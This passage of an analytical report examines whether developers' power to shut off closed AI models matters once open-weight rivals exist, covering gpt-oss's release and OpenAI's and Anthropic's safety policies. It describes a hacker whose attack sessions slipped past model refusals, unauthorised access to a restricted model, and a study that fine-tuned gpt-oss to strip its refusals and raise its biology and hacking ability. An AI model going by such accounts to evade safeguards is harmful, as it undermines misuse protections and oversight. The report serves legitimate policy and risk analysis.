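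This hacker used closed models even though capable open ones, such as DeepSeek's, were already available. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 may have worked better, or may just have been familiar and easy to use. Either way, the hacker had little reason to switch, because in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and none of these flags stopped the work for long. The developers' power to cut the hacker off was of no use here because they seem not to have recognised the attacks, and open models played no part in that.

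Nobody knows what the hacker would have done after losing both accounts. Uren thinks the same attacks would now be easy with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that people can run on their own computers. That is a judgement rather than a test result, but open models are strongest at routine hacking. A weaker substitute would hurt someone who depends on the model for expertise more than it would hurt an expert who can fill in the gaps. A ban might therefore have stopped this hacker for a while in early 2026, but it might have less effect on a similar hacker today.

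Other people have gone to some trouble to reach a closed model. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 outsiders used information from a data breach to gain access to Mythos, which was then restricted to selected organisations. They presumably wanted something that the free models of the time didn't offer. If a developer detects such an intrusion and cuts these people off, they lose something they can't yet replace.

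Malware takedowns provide the best evidence of what criminals do after losing a tool. They have both pushed criminals to other tools and delayed their attacks. Rhadamanthys gained customers when police shut down other malware services. When police later disrupted Rhadamanthys, its customers lost time rebuilding their attacks. Proofpoint also found that the takedowns made criminals trust one another less, and that some malware brokers became stricter about whom they would sell to.

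The Proofpoint findings that Uren reports don't include a figure for the time lost. Only some of these effects are likely to carry over to AI models. A hacker whose attack software is built around one model may have to adjust and test it with another, which takes time. But the hacker can download GLM-5.2 from a public website without having to trust a criminal broker. Police can also target a malware service again if it recovers, as they did with TrickBot and Bumblebee in May 2025, because it depends on servers they can find and seize. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer has no supplier to lose, so may only have to switch once.

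## Did open rivals lead OpenAI to release gpt-oss?

Open rivals were a large part of why OpenAI released gpt-oss, mainly because it did not want the world's developers to build on Chinese models. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little danger, because other companies had already published models of similar ability. But the tests behind that argument came after OpenAI had announced its plan to publish.

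A closed developer can lose customers and influence to rivals' open models, which gives it a commercial and political motive to publish its own weights even if it still thinks closed models are safer. It may also decide that, because those models are available, withholding its weights no longer protects anyone, which is the argument about the off switch.

The commercial motive makes sense only if many people will use the new model instead of a rival's, while the safety argument works only if dangerous people will gain little from that new model.

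### From DeepSeek's R1 to gpt-oss

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with the best American ones at a much lower cost. In *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, Gordon describes how American technology shares then slumped and a rush of Chinese open models followed. R1 also threatened OpenAI's business, which depended on charging for access to models that nobody could download.

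Later that month a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that some colleagues did not share this view and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the full answer.

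In February Altman was considering either a model about as good as OpenAI's o3-mini, which would need a powerful chip, or one small enough to run on a phone. In a poll on X, 53.9% of respondents preferred the first, according to DIGITIMES. On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open model within several months. OpenAI was not short of money or users. It had just raised $40 billion, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025).

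In July OpenAI postponed the release to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. This was one of several delays, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. OpenAI had good reason to test first. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI could not add safeguards to the models or revoke anyone's access once they were published.

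OpenAI published both models on 5 August. The larger one runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which it kept closed.

### The reasons Altman and Brockman gave

Altman stated the political motive most plainly at a media briefing in August, saying that most of the world would have ended up building on Chinese open models if OpenAI had not published a model of its own. NDTV reported that this was not the only factor but that it "loomed large". In a launch statement, Altman also looked forward to people building on American technology based on "democratic values".

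Altman was saying that refusing to release open models would change a great deal, because it would leave Chinese companies to supply them. His argument differs from the excuse that someone else will do it anyway, which implies that refusing would change nothing.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave mostly commercial reasons for the release. According to VentureBeat, he described the open models as complementary to OpenAI's other products. Many companies were using free models for simple work and paying OpenAI for harder work, and Semafor reported that Brockman expected them to prefer "one provider" for everything.

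Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Goldman that a purely closed developer would miss some customers, such as a bank that refuses to send its customers' data to an outside cloud or a factory that wants AI in a machine with no internet connection. Interconnects' *gpt-oss* also identifies businesses as the target. OpenAI did not publish the base models (the versions not yet trained to follow instructions), which would have been more useful to researchers.

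Altman also had reasons for the release that did not depend on rivals. He argued in the launch statement that people should be able to control and modify their own AI, and that an open model would protect their privacy and allow new kinds of research. He expected "far more good than bad" to come of it. These reasons may have been sincere, but they applied just as well in 2023, when OpenAI published no language model's weights, so they do not explain why it changed course in 2025. The timing suggests that DeepSeek influenced the decision, since OpenAI made no public commitment to an open model until after R1 appeared.

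Neither Altman nor Brockman claimed in these statements that withholding weights had become useless for safety. On the day of the March announcement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that open models would spread democratic AI but that closed models have important safeguards that prevent misuse, which comes close to saying that withholding weights still helps safety. Rao thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides" by calling open models dangerous while wanting the influence that comes with them. But a company can consistently believe that publishing weights reduces safety and that the political and commercial benefits justify it.

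Public statements are imperfect evidence of motives. A company that wants favours from the US government has a reason to talk about China. Executives may also have discussed the safety argument privately in March, though OpenAI has made that argument publicly mainly in its technical documents.

### The worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Other developers had mostly tested how often their open models refused dangerous requests, but those tests reveal little about a model that anyone can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might.

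OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for answering dangerous requests until it refused almost none, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version further in biology and web search, and another on hacking puzzles. Their imagined attacker had skilled engineers, suitable data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers could match, and did not publish the altered models.

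Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with three Chinese open-weight models: a May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They also compared both versions with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger protection. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

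| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
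| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than R1 with web search |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

The retrained model was very good at answering written questions about biology. On the long questions about biological threats, it scored above 20%, the researchers' approximate score for human experts. The published version scored zero on these questions because it refused to answer. Both versions were worse than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. On the new set of unpublished procedures, no model reached 36.4%, the score that marked a strong human expert.

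OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the amount it used from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. Halving the biology data seems to have achieved little, though we can't infer from this what a stricter filter would do.

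Practice at hacking hardly improved the model, because its failures came mostly from weak general skills, such as managing its time and using its tools, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden inside a company's network probably could not.

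Wallace and colleagues say their results may be too low because they had little training data and used simple tools. Another attacker might also get more out of the model by restoring the biology material that OpenAI had left out. But the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because it did not retrain the Chinese models, which an attacker could also improve.

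### How rivals' models entered the decision

OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High level. This is a question of absolute risk, which does not depend on what other companies have released. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss was below High in both biology and hacking even after retraining. OpenAI then asked about marginal risk, meaning whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. It found that at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

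Wallace and colleagues explain that they relied more on comparisons with existing models than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little once the weights were public. This resembles the argument about the off switch, since OpenAI accepted that it would lose control over gpt-oss but treated the loss as less serious because people could already download similar models.

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that the findings "informed our decision to release" the models. They cannot have given OpenAI the idea, because all three open models in the comparison came out after Altman announced the plan in March. OpenAI also explains in the model card that it looked into the second question because it already planned to publish. The comparison could still have stopped the release, but OpenAI did not specify how large an advance in biology would have been too large, so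 it is hard to tell how close OpenAI came to stopping.

In the published comparison, Wallace and colleagues used only o3 as a baseline for hacking, because even the best released models were well below OpenAI's High threshold. The argument from open rivals therefore helped to justify the release only for biology, since OpenAI could clear gpt-oss on hacking without it.

The comparison also leaves out ease of use. OpenAI promoted gpt-oss as cheap to run, and Altman called it "the best and most usable open model in the world". Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and needs far more hardware. A criminal without that hardware would have to use Kimi K2 through a hosting company, which might close the account, but could run gpt-oss privately on one chip. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could matter and that they did not measure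 it.

Features that attract a bank to a free model, such as low cost and privacy, may also attract a fraudster. The commercial motive and the safety argument therefore conflict unless lawful users care much more about these features than dangerous users do.

The comparison also didn't cover faults in the model itself, for which an off switch is more valuable. When OpenAI asked gpt-oss-120b about public figures without letting it search the web, the model gave false answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini. It was also worse than o4-mini at following a software developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. OpenAI pointed out that developers could retrain the model to correct such weaknesses. It also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in the models, which could help it improve later models but not the copies already downloaded.

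### The moving baseline

At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Then Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to its tests. It concluded that these two models were already so capable that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

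The marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss therefore fell during the tests, although gpt-oss had become no safer. OpenAI was right to include the new models in the baseline, because an attacker in August could download them. But a developer using this method can make almost any model acceptable by waiting for rivals to release more capable open models.

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought one of the biology results looked like a substantial jump, and objected that the process could repeat. OpenAI had released a better model because it was not too much better than what already existed, and the next developer can then measure its own model against gpt-oss. If every developer may publish a model that scores up to four points above the best open one on a test of dangerous capabilities, five releases could raise the best open score by 20 points without anyone breaking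 the rule.

Wallace and colleagues likewise warn that a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level unless developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI thus addresses the moving baseline with its High threshold, which should stay fixed whatever rivals publish. Zvi thought it was right to combine an absolute limit with a relative one, provided that OpenAI would really have cancelled the release if the answers had been different. He also accepted that matching a danger somebody else has already created does not make things much worse.

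David Manheim, who generally opposes publishing the most advanced models, agreed that gpt-oss probably offered little beyond what people could already get from other developers without being monitored. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was less sure that it was below the absolute limit, and saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge it High risk. Greenblatt still thought the release made the world safer on balance.

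Zvi's main objection was that gpt-oss would help the Chinese developers it was supposed to compete with. They could train their own models on its written reasoning, which OpenAI had published without filtering, and learn from it how OpenAI trains its models. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that OpenAI had earlier given a similar reason for not releasing open models at all. OpenAI seems to have taken some care to limit what it revealed. According to Goldman, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis noted that the company built gpt-oss only from publicly known components. That protects the design, but rivals can still learn from the model's answers. To the extent that Zvi is right, the release would have helped all developers improve their next models.

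### Who checked OpenAI's judgement

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and created the test that uses unpublished procedures, so that the model could not have seen the answers. It declined to apply a more demanding testing method to every evaluation because it expected little further gain.

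OpenAI wanted its reviewers to make only suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk and that its staff could carry out within 14 working days (METR, 2025). METR did not evaluate whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also did not consider attackers with larger budgets than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that makes major improvements to the model for good reasons and then publishes the result. A series of legitimate improvements could therefore create a danger that the study would have missed.

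METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an early draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

METR's most important complaint was about the absolute limit. It asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding that a model is High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, likely threats and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were, how it had chosen them or how it had recorded them.

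These thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which uses published laboratory procedures. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA might be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. One recommendation was to drop it from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests did not.

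Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the company for retraining the model, consulting outsiders and publishing which advice it had rejected. OpenAI was more open about its testing than most companies that publish weights. But the reviewers could only advise, and OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, decided whether it was safe enough. Nobody outside the company could check whether the model had exceeded the limit that was supposed to keep a moving baseline under control.

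### What OpenAI kept closed

OpenAI did not publish its best models. When it released gpt-oss-120b, o3 was better on nearly all the tests of dangerous abilities, and GPT-5 was about to appear. Goldman reports that OpenAI also kept secret the training data and methods behind its most advanced models. A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its strongest closed model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach "Critical", a level above High, for hacking. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step, so OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it.

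OpenAI may still accept the argument from open rivals, because the argument applies only to models that have an open equal, and neither GPT-5 nor Astra had one at release. OpenAI could believe that its control over gpt-oss was worth little and its control over Astra a great deal.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep its best models closed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a conference in July 2025 that leading companies would rather sell such a valuable asset than give it to competitors. Companies that are behind have more to gain from publishing their models, because it shows what they can do and wins goodwill. Rao had predicted in April that OpenAI would publish a model that was good, but not good enough to compete with the ones it sold.

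OpenAI's older closed models are a better test. By late 2026, open models had clearly overtaken o3 and GPT-4o, so publishing those two would have given attackers little they didn't already have. There is no sign that OpenAI has published them. Even when publishing a model would add little risk, a company still needs a reason to do it. An outdated model might win few customers and could reveal something about how OpenAI builds its current ones.

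In October 2025 OpenAI also released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of specialised models adapted from gpt-oss that check text against a safety policy written by the user. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a more capable general-purpose open-weight successor to gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI lists nine releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026, including several versions of GPT-6, and none is open-weight. The company was still using gpt-oss-120b to test its new chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, from August 2026.

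If Altman wanted to stop developers from building on Chinese models, one release was not enough, since Chinese models were still the most used on OpenRouter in June 2026. Two changes since 2025 favoured another release. The competitive pressure Altman described had grown, and open models had become much more capable, which would have lowered the marginal risk of a stronger gpt-oss.

The absolute limit may be one reason it has not come. Wallace and colleagues predicted that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and that developers would then need new ways to publish safely. An open model able to compete with GLM-5.3 in late 2026 would have to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's tests might well put it at High or above, whatever Chinese companies had already published. OpenAI has not given this as its reason, and the income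 from its closed models may be enough to explain the absence.

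## Did open rivals lead closed developers to offer models on customers' own hardware?

Competition from open models may have made closed developers more eager to install their models on customers' premises, but there is little evidence that it was the main reason. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all installed models this way or begun to offer it since January 2025, mostly for governments and regulated businesses that can't send sensitive data to an outside cloud. Security rules and data laws would have created much of that demand even without open models.

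### Which closed models run on customers' premises

OpenAI was the first to do this. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. In August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. Researchers at the other nuclear weapons laboratories also use the machine.

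Google turned the idea into a product that any large organisation can buy. Google Distributed Cloud runs Google's cloud software on computers inside the customer's own data centre. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced in April that the system would run Gemini, Google's main closed model. Customers can choose a version connected to Google or an air-gapped one, which has no connection to outside networks. The US government had already authorised the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work.

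Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud on 27 August 2025, while the connected version was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early customers. By September 2026, Google was also offering Gemini on connected hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*.

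Anthropic joined them on 2 December 2026. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that Claude could run inside customers' data centres "for the first time", through AWS AI Factories. These are private computing centres that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, builds and operates on a customer's site. Customers can choose Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but Fable is available only in some countries.

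Amazon said that a Turkish bank, Akbank, and two Brazilian companies, Forlex and Petrobras, were "looking to" install Claude. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Akbank as already using it. Amazon's more cautious wording is probably right, since AWS says an AI Factory normally takes three to six months to set up once the data centre is ready.

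OpenAI's closed models are becoming available through AI Factories too, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) also mentions the OpenAI offer.

There is less evidence about other developers. Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* reported that xAI said in July 2025 it would offer models for "classified and restricted environments", but this does not establish that any customer runs Grok on its own machines. Sacra's *OpenAI becomes cloud neutral supplier* describes Cohere and Mistral as having emphasised flexibility in where their models run, which is too general to show how much control either company keeps.

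### What a developer can still do after installation

In an AI Factory, the customer provides the building, electricity and cooling, and AWS runs the rest. AWS explains that administrators manage the system through the nearby group of Amazon data centres it belongs to. Business Quarter adds that this management link remains even though the customer's prompts and Claude's answers stay in the building.

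The vendors therefore still seem able to shut the models off. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, notes that AWS and Anthropic decide which models each country gets, and that the customer has no say if they withdraw one or a government bans its export. Neither company describes a way to run the system entirely offline. If the US government repeated its June order against Fable 5, a foreign bank running the model on its own premises would probably lose it along with everyone else. It is less clear what would happen if the bank refused to cooperate and disconnected the system first.

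Anthropic gives up more of its ability to notice misuse. Amazon says its latest security hardware, Nitro v7, prevents AWS staff from reading customers' data, and that model developers have no access to the data either. Cornelißen found no independent check of the claim about AWS staff. If Amazon is right, Anthropic could still withdraw Claude after hearing about a problem, but it couldn't discover the problem by reading the conversations. An employee who used the bank's copy to plan a fraud would be much harder to catch than a customer who did the same on Anthropic's own service.

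A developer also can't remotely shut down a model on an air-gapped system, because the system has no outside connection. Google can refuse to supply new versions of Gemini, but shutting down an installed copy would require someone to enter the building with the customer's permission. OpenAI is probably in the same position at Los Alamos, where its model runs on a government computer on a classified network. Anthropic likewise told a court that it had no kill switch for Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems.

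OpenAI chose differently in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a "cloud-only deployment" in which OpenAI runs the safety systems and can update the classifiers that check how the military uses its models. It also rules out installing models on edge devices (equipment in the field) because the military might use them there in autonomous weapons. A developer can therefore serve a military customer without giving up its ability to shut the model off.

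| Arrangement | Can the developer see how people use the model? | Can it stop the model without the customer's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in an AWS AI Factory | No, according to Amazon | Probably, through AWS |
| Gemini on a connected Google system | Unclear | Probably, since Google manages the hardware |
| Gemini on an air-gapped Google system | Not from outside | No |
| o3 at Los Alamos | Probably not | Probably not |
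| OpenAI's cloud service for the Pentagon | Partly, through its classifiers | Probably |

Even with air-gapped systems, Google gives up far less control than it would by publishing the weights, because it knows which organisations have Gemini. But the developer does lose the power to act against the customer's wishes. If a hospital's air-gapped copy of Gemini started giving dangerous medical advice, the hospital would want the repair as much as Google did and would let the engineers in. An army might refuse to let them in if it liked what its model was doing.

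The argument from open rivals gives a developer little reason to accept this loss. It applies best to criminals who can switch to another model, and a nuclear weapons laboratory has few such users.

### Evidence that open rivals were the reason

Google's sales material provides the best evidence. Shirodkar wrote that organisations that had to keep data on their own premises had been unable to use the latest AI, and that "their only options have been open-source models and tools". Most had to assemble the hardware and software themselves. So Google knew that open models were its main competition for these customers, and it offered Gemini as a better alternative that was easier to run.

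But Shirodkar's account starts with the rules that kept these customers out of the cloud. They used open models because no closed developer would offer a model on the customers' own hardware. The same Google system also runs open models, so Google could sell the hardware to customers who preferred them.

The claim that open rivals led Anthropic to offer Claude on customers' own hardware rests on a journalist's inference. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, observes that businesses are increasingly running open models on their own hardware, where they don't have to trust an AI company. AI Factories let Claude run in data centres where a closed model otherwise could not. Competition from open models is a plausible motive, and business spending on platforms that serve them had been growing. But Anthropic is not known to have said that it agreed to the arrangement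 for this reason.

The timing is hard to interpret. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Los Alamos announced its agreement with OpenAI ten days later. The two sides must have been negotiating before R1 came out, so R1 can hardly have prompted the deal, though it could have affected how OpenAI presented it. Google's announcement came less than three months after R1, which is long enough to change marketing but short for planning a product that had to run on new Nvidia hardware.

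Amazon announced the Claude offer four weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because strong open models came out so often in 2026 that almost any launch would have followed one closely.

In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed models, and a bank could have run it privately. Google announced its product more than eight months later, and Anthropic took over two years. These delays suggest that a good open model alone was not enough to make closed developers follow. They may have reacted only when they saw customers leaving, but no developer has published figures on how many sales it lost to open models.

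Cornelißen concludes that a company running Claude in its own data centre can be much more confident that the vendor can't see its data, but can't be sure of keeping the model if the vendor no longer wants to supply it or is no longer allowed to. Cornelißen recommends open models to anyone who takes that risk seriously. Anthropic's offer could therefore win back customers who chose open models for privacy, but it would do little to reassure a foreign customer alarmed by the loss of Fable 5 in June.

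### Other explanations

Los Alamos National Laboratory needed a model that worked on a closed network. According to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), the plan had "always been" to move its Venado supercomputer to one, and a model on OpenAI's public service would have been no use there. OpenAI had a political reason to agree to the deal. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), OpenAI presented it as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration and support American leadership.

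Data law explains much of the commercial demand. Akbank has to follow local rules about where it keeps its data. AWS launched AI Factories in December 2025, a year before Claude was available in customers' buildings. It promoted them as a way to meet "digital sovereignty requirements", meaning a country's rules on who controls its data and computing (AWS, 2025). Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* promotes the air-gapped version in much the same terms.

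Large American banks made related demands even when they used Claude in the cloud. Eight members of a group that includes Goldman Sachs and Citi spent months working out with Anthropic who should hold the data and the encryption keys, and when a person could read a conversation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic responded in September 2026 by letting customers store the records it uses to detect misuse. The banks were concerned about their regulators, and would have been whether or not they could download GLM-5.3.

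Amazon has its own reasons for making the Claude offer. Some customers have spare space and electricity in their data centres but nobody to build an AI system there, and AWS can sell them its chips and services. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* points out that Amazon also competes with companies such as Oracle, HPE and Dell, which offer similar systems. Amazon published the weights of its own open model, Ergo, the day before it announced the Claude offer, so it can profit from customers who want an open model as well as those who want Claude.

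Better security hardware may explain why Anthropic agreed in 2026 and not earlier. Amazon says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, and Сизов reports that Amazon gave Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic allowed the installation. The requirements presumably cover theft of the weights, which is a greater worry when the computers are in somebody else's building. A developer that thought open rivals had made its control worthless would have had less reason to insist on such requirements, although it would still want to protect a valuable product.

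Open rivals could have had some influence even if these explanations are right. Without open models, a bank that couldn't use the cloud would have bought no advanced AI, so Anthropic would still have earned money by finding a way to supply it. But when open models are available, the bank may build its systems around one and never switch, so a developer that waits risks losing the customer for good. That risk could have brought the products forward by months or years. Records of contracts that Google or Anthropic lost to open models, and of what their managers said about them, would show how much this competition mattered.

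### Did gpt-oss meet the same demand?

OpenAI had another way to serve customers who wanted to keep their data in-house. A bank could run gpt-oss on its own hardware without asking OpenAI or Amazon to install anything, and still pay OpenAI for harder work that didn't involve confidential data.

If this worked, open rivals led OpenAI to publish a weaker model and helped it keep its stronger ones on computers it could control. Los Alamos was an exception, since it was already running o3 in the month gpt-oss appeared. The weapons laboratory had a supercomputer, so it had little use for gpt-oss, which was designed to fit on one chip.

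By December 2026 gpt-oss was 16 months old and Chinese open models were much better. A business that wanted a better private model from OpenAI could not download one, which may be why OpenAI joined the AWS programme. But Amazon was also looking for models to put in its AI Factories, and OpenAI has not said whether customers needed a more capable model than gpt-oss.

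## How do developers' safety policies respond to what rivals release?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both let a rival's conduct change the company's own commitments. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic no longer promises to stop development on its own while others continue. Neither policy implies that the ability to shut down a model is worthless, and both apply to any rival, including one that keeps its weights private.

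Developers' safety policies are largely voluntary. A company names the abilities that could do great harm, tests its models for them, and plans stronger safeguards for models that cross a threshold.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI writes under "Marginal risk" that if another leading developer had a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, everyone could be in more danger and OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to help. In that case, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of ability.

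Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival develops or releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it can rigorously confirm that this has happened and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's summary of the policy, mentions only a rival that releases such a model, but the full policy also covers one that develops it without releasing it.

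An open-weight release would be the easiest case to confirm, because anyone can test the model. OpenAI could also easily stay more protective than its rival, because almost any filter on its own service would be stronger than refusals that users can remove. The main remaining limit would be OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk, and OpenAI gives no figure for what counts as a "meaningful" increase.

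That judgement matters because two models can both be rated High and still differ greatly in capability. Suppose an open model only just reaches High in hacking, while OpenAI's newest model is far above that threshold but not yet Critical. The open model could trigger the clause, but if OpenAI then weakened its filters, attackers would gain abilities that the open model lacks.

Rivals' releases can't change which models OpenAI rates High in biology, because OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools available in 2021. A model that helps enough is High even if people can already download others that help as much. This avoids the moving baseline that critics of gpt-oss worried about, although OpenAI could still lower the safeguards it requires for High models.

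Rivals' releases also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group looks at other companies' models that have passed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. The conditions in the marginal-risk clause don't apply to this step. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but outsiders may still find it hard to tell how much a rival's model influenced the decision.

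OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. It had judged gpt-oss to be below the High threshold, so it had no required safeguards to lower for that model, and it strengthened its safeguards in response to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability.

OpenAI has since added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law, and says it will keep using and developing the older policy alongside it. The newer document has a simpler deployment rule, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model with more than an acceptable level of remaining risk until it has reduced that risk. The rule itself makes no exception for what rivals have done.

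### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't put those measures in place, it would have to stop, regardless of what competitors did. A footnote made one exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

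Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which it argued that the total risk depends on what all developers do. It said that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that stopping would not help anyone and that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

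Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry-wide measures by example and by lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. It had found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently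 not possible".

Without competitors, Anthropic would still have had trouble with these problems, but it could have waited until it had better tests and security without worrying about being overtaken.

This reasoning differs from the argument about the off switch because Anthropic was worried about losing its influence over how the industry develops AI. A closed rival could take that influence as easily as an open one, perhaps more easily, since the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones.

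Like the argument about the off switch, however, this argument is less convincing for accidents, because a pause would delay any accident with Anthropic's own next model even if every rival continued. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the promise in advance to avoid facing the choice later.

### What Anthropic still promises

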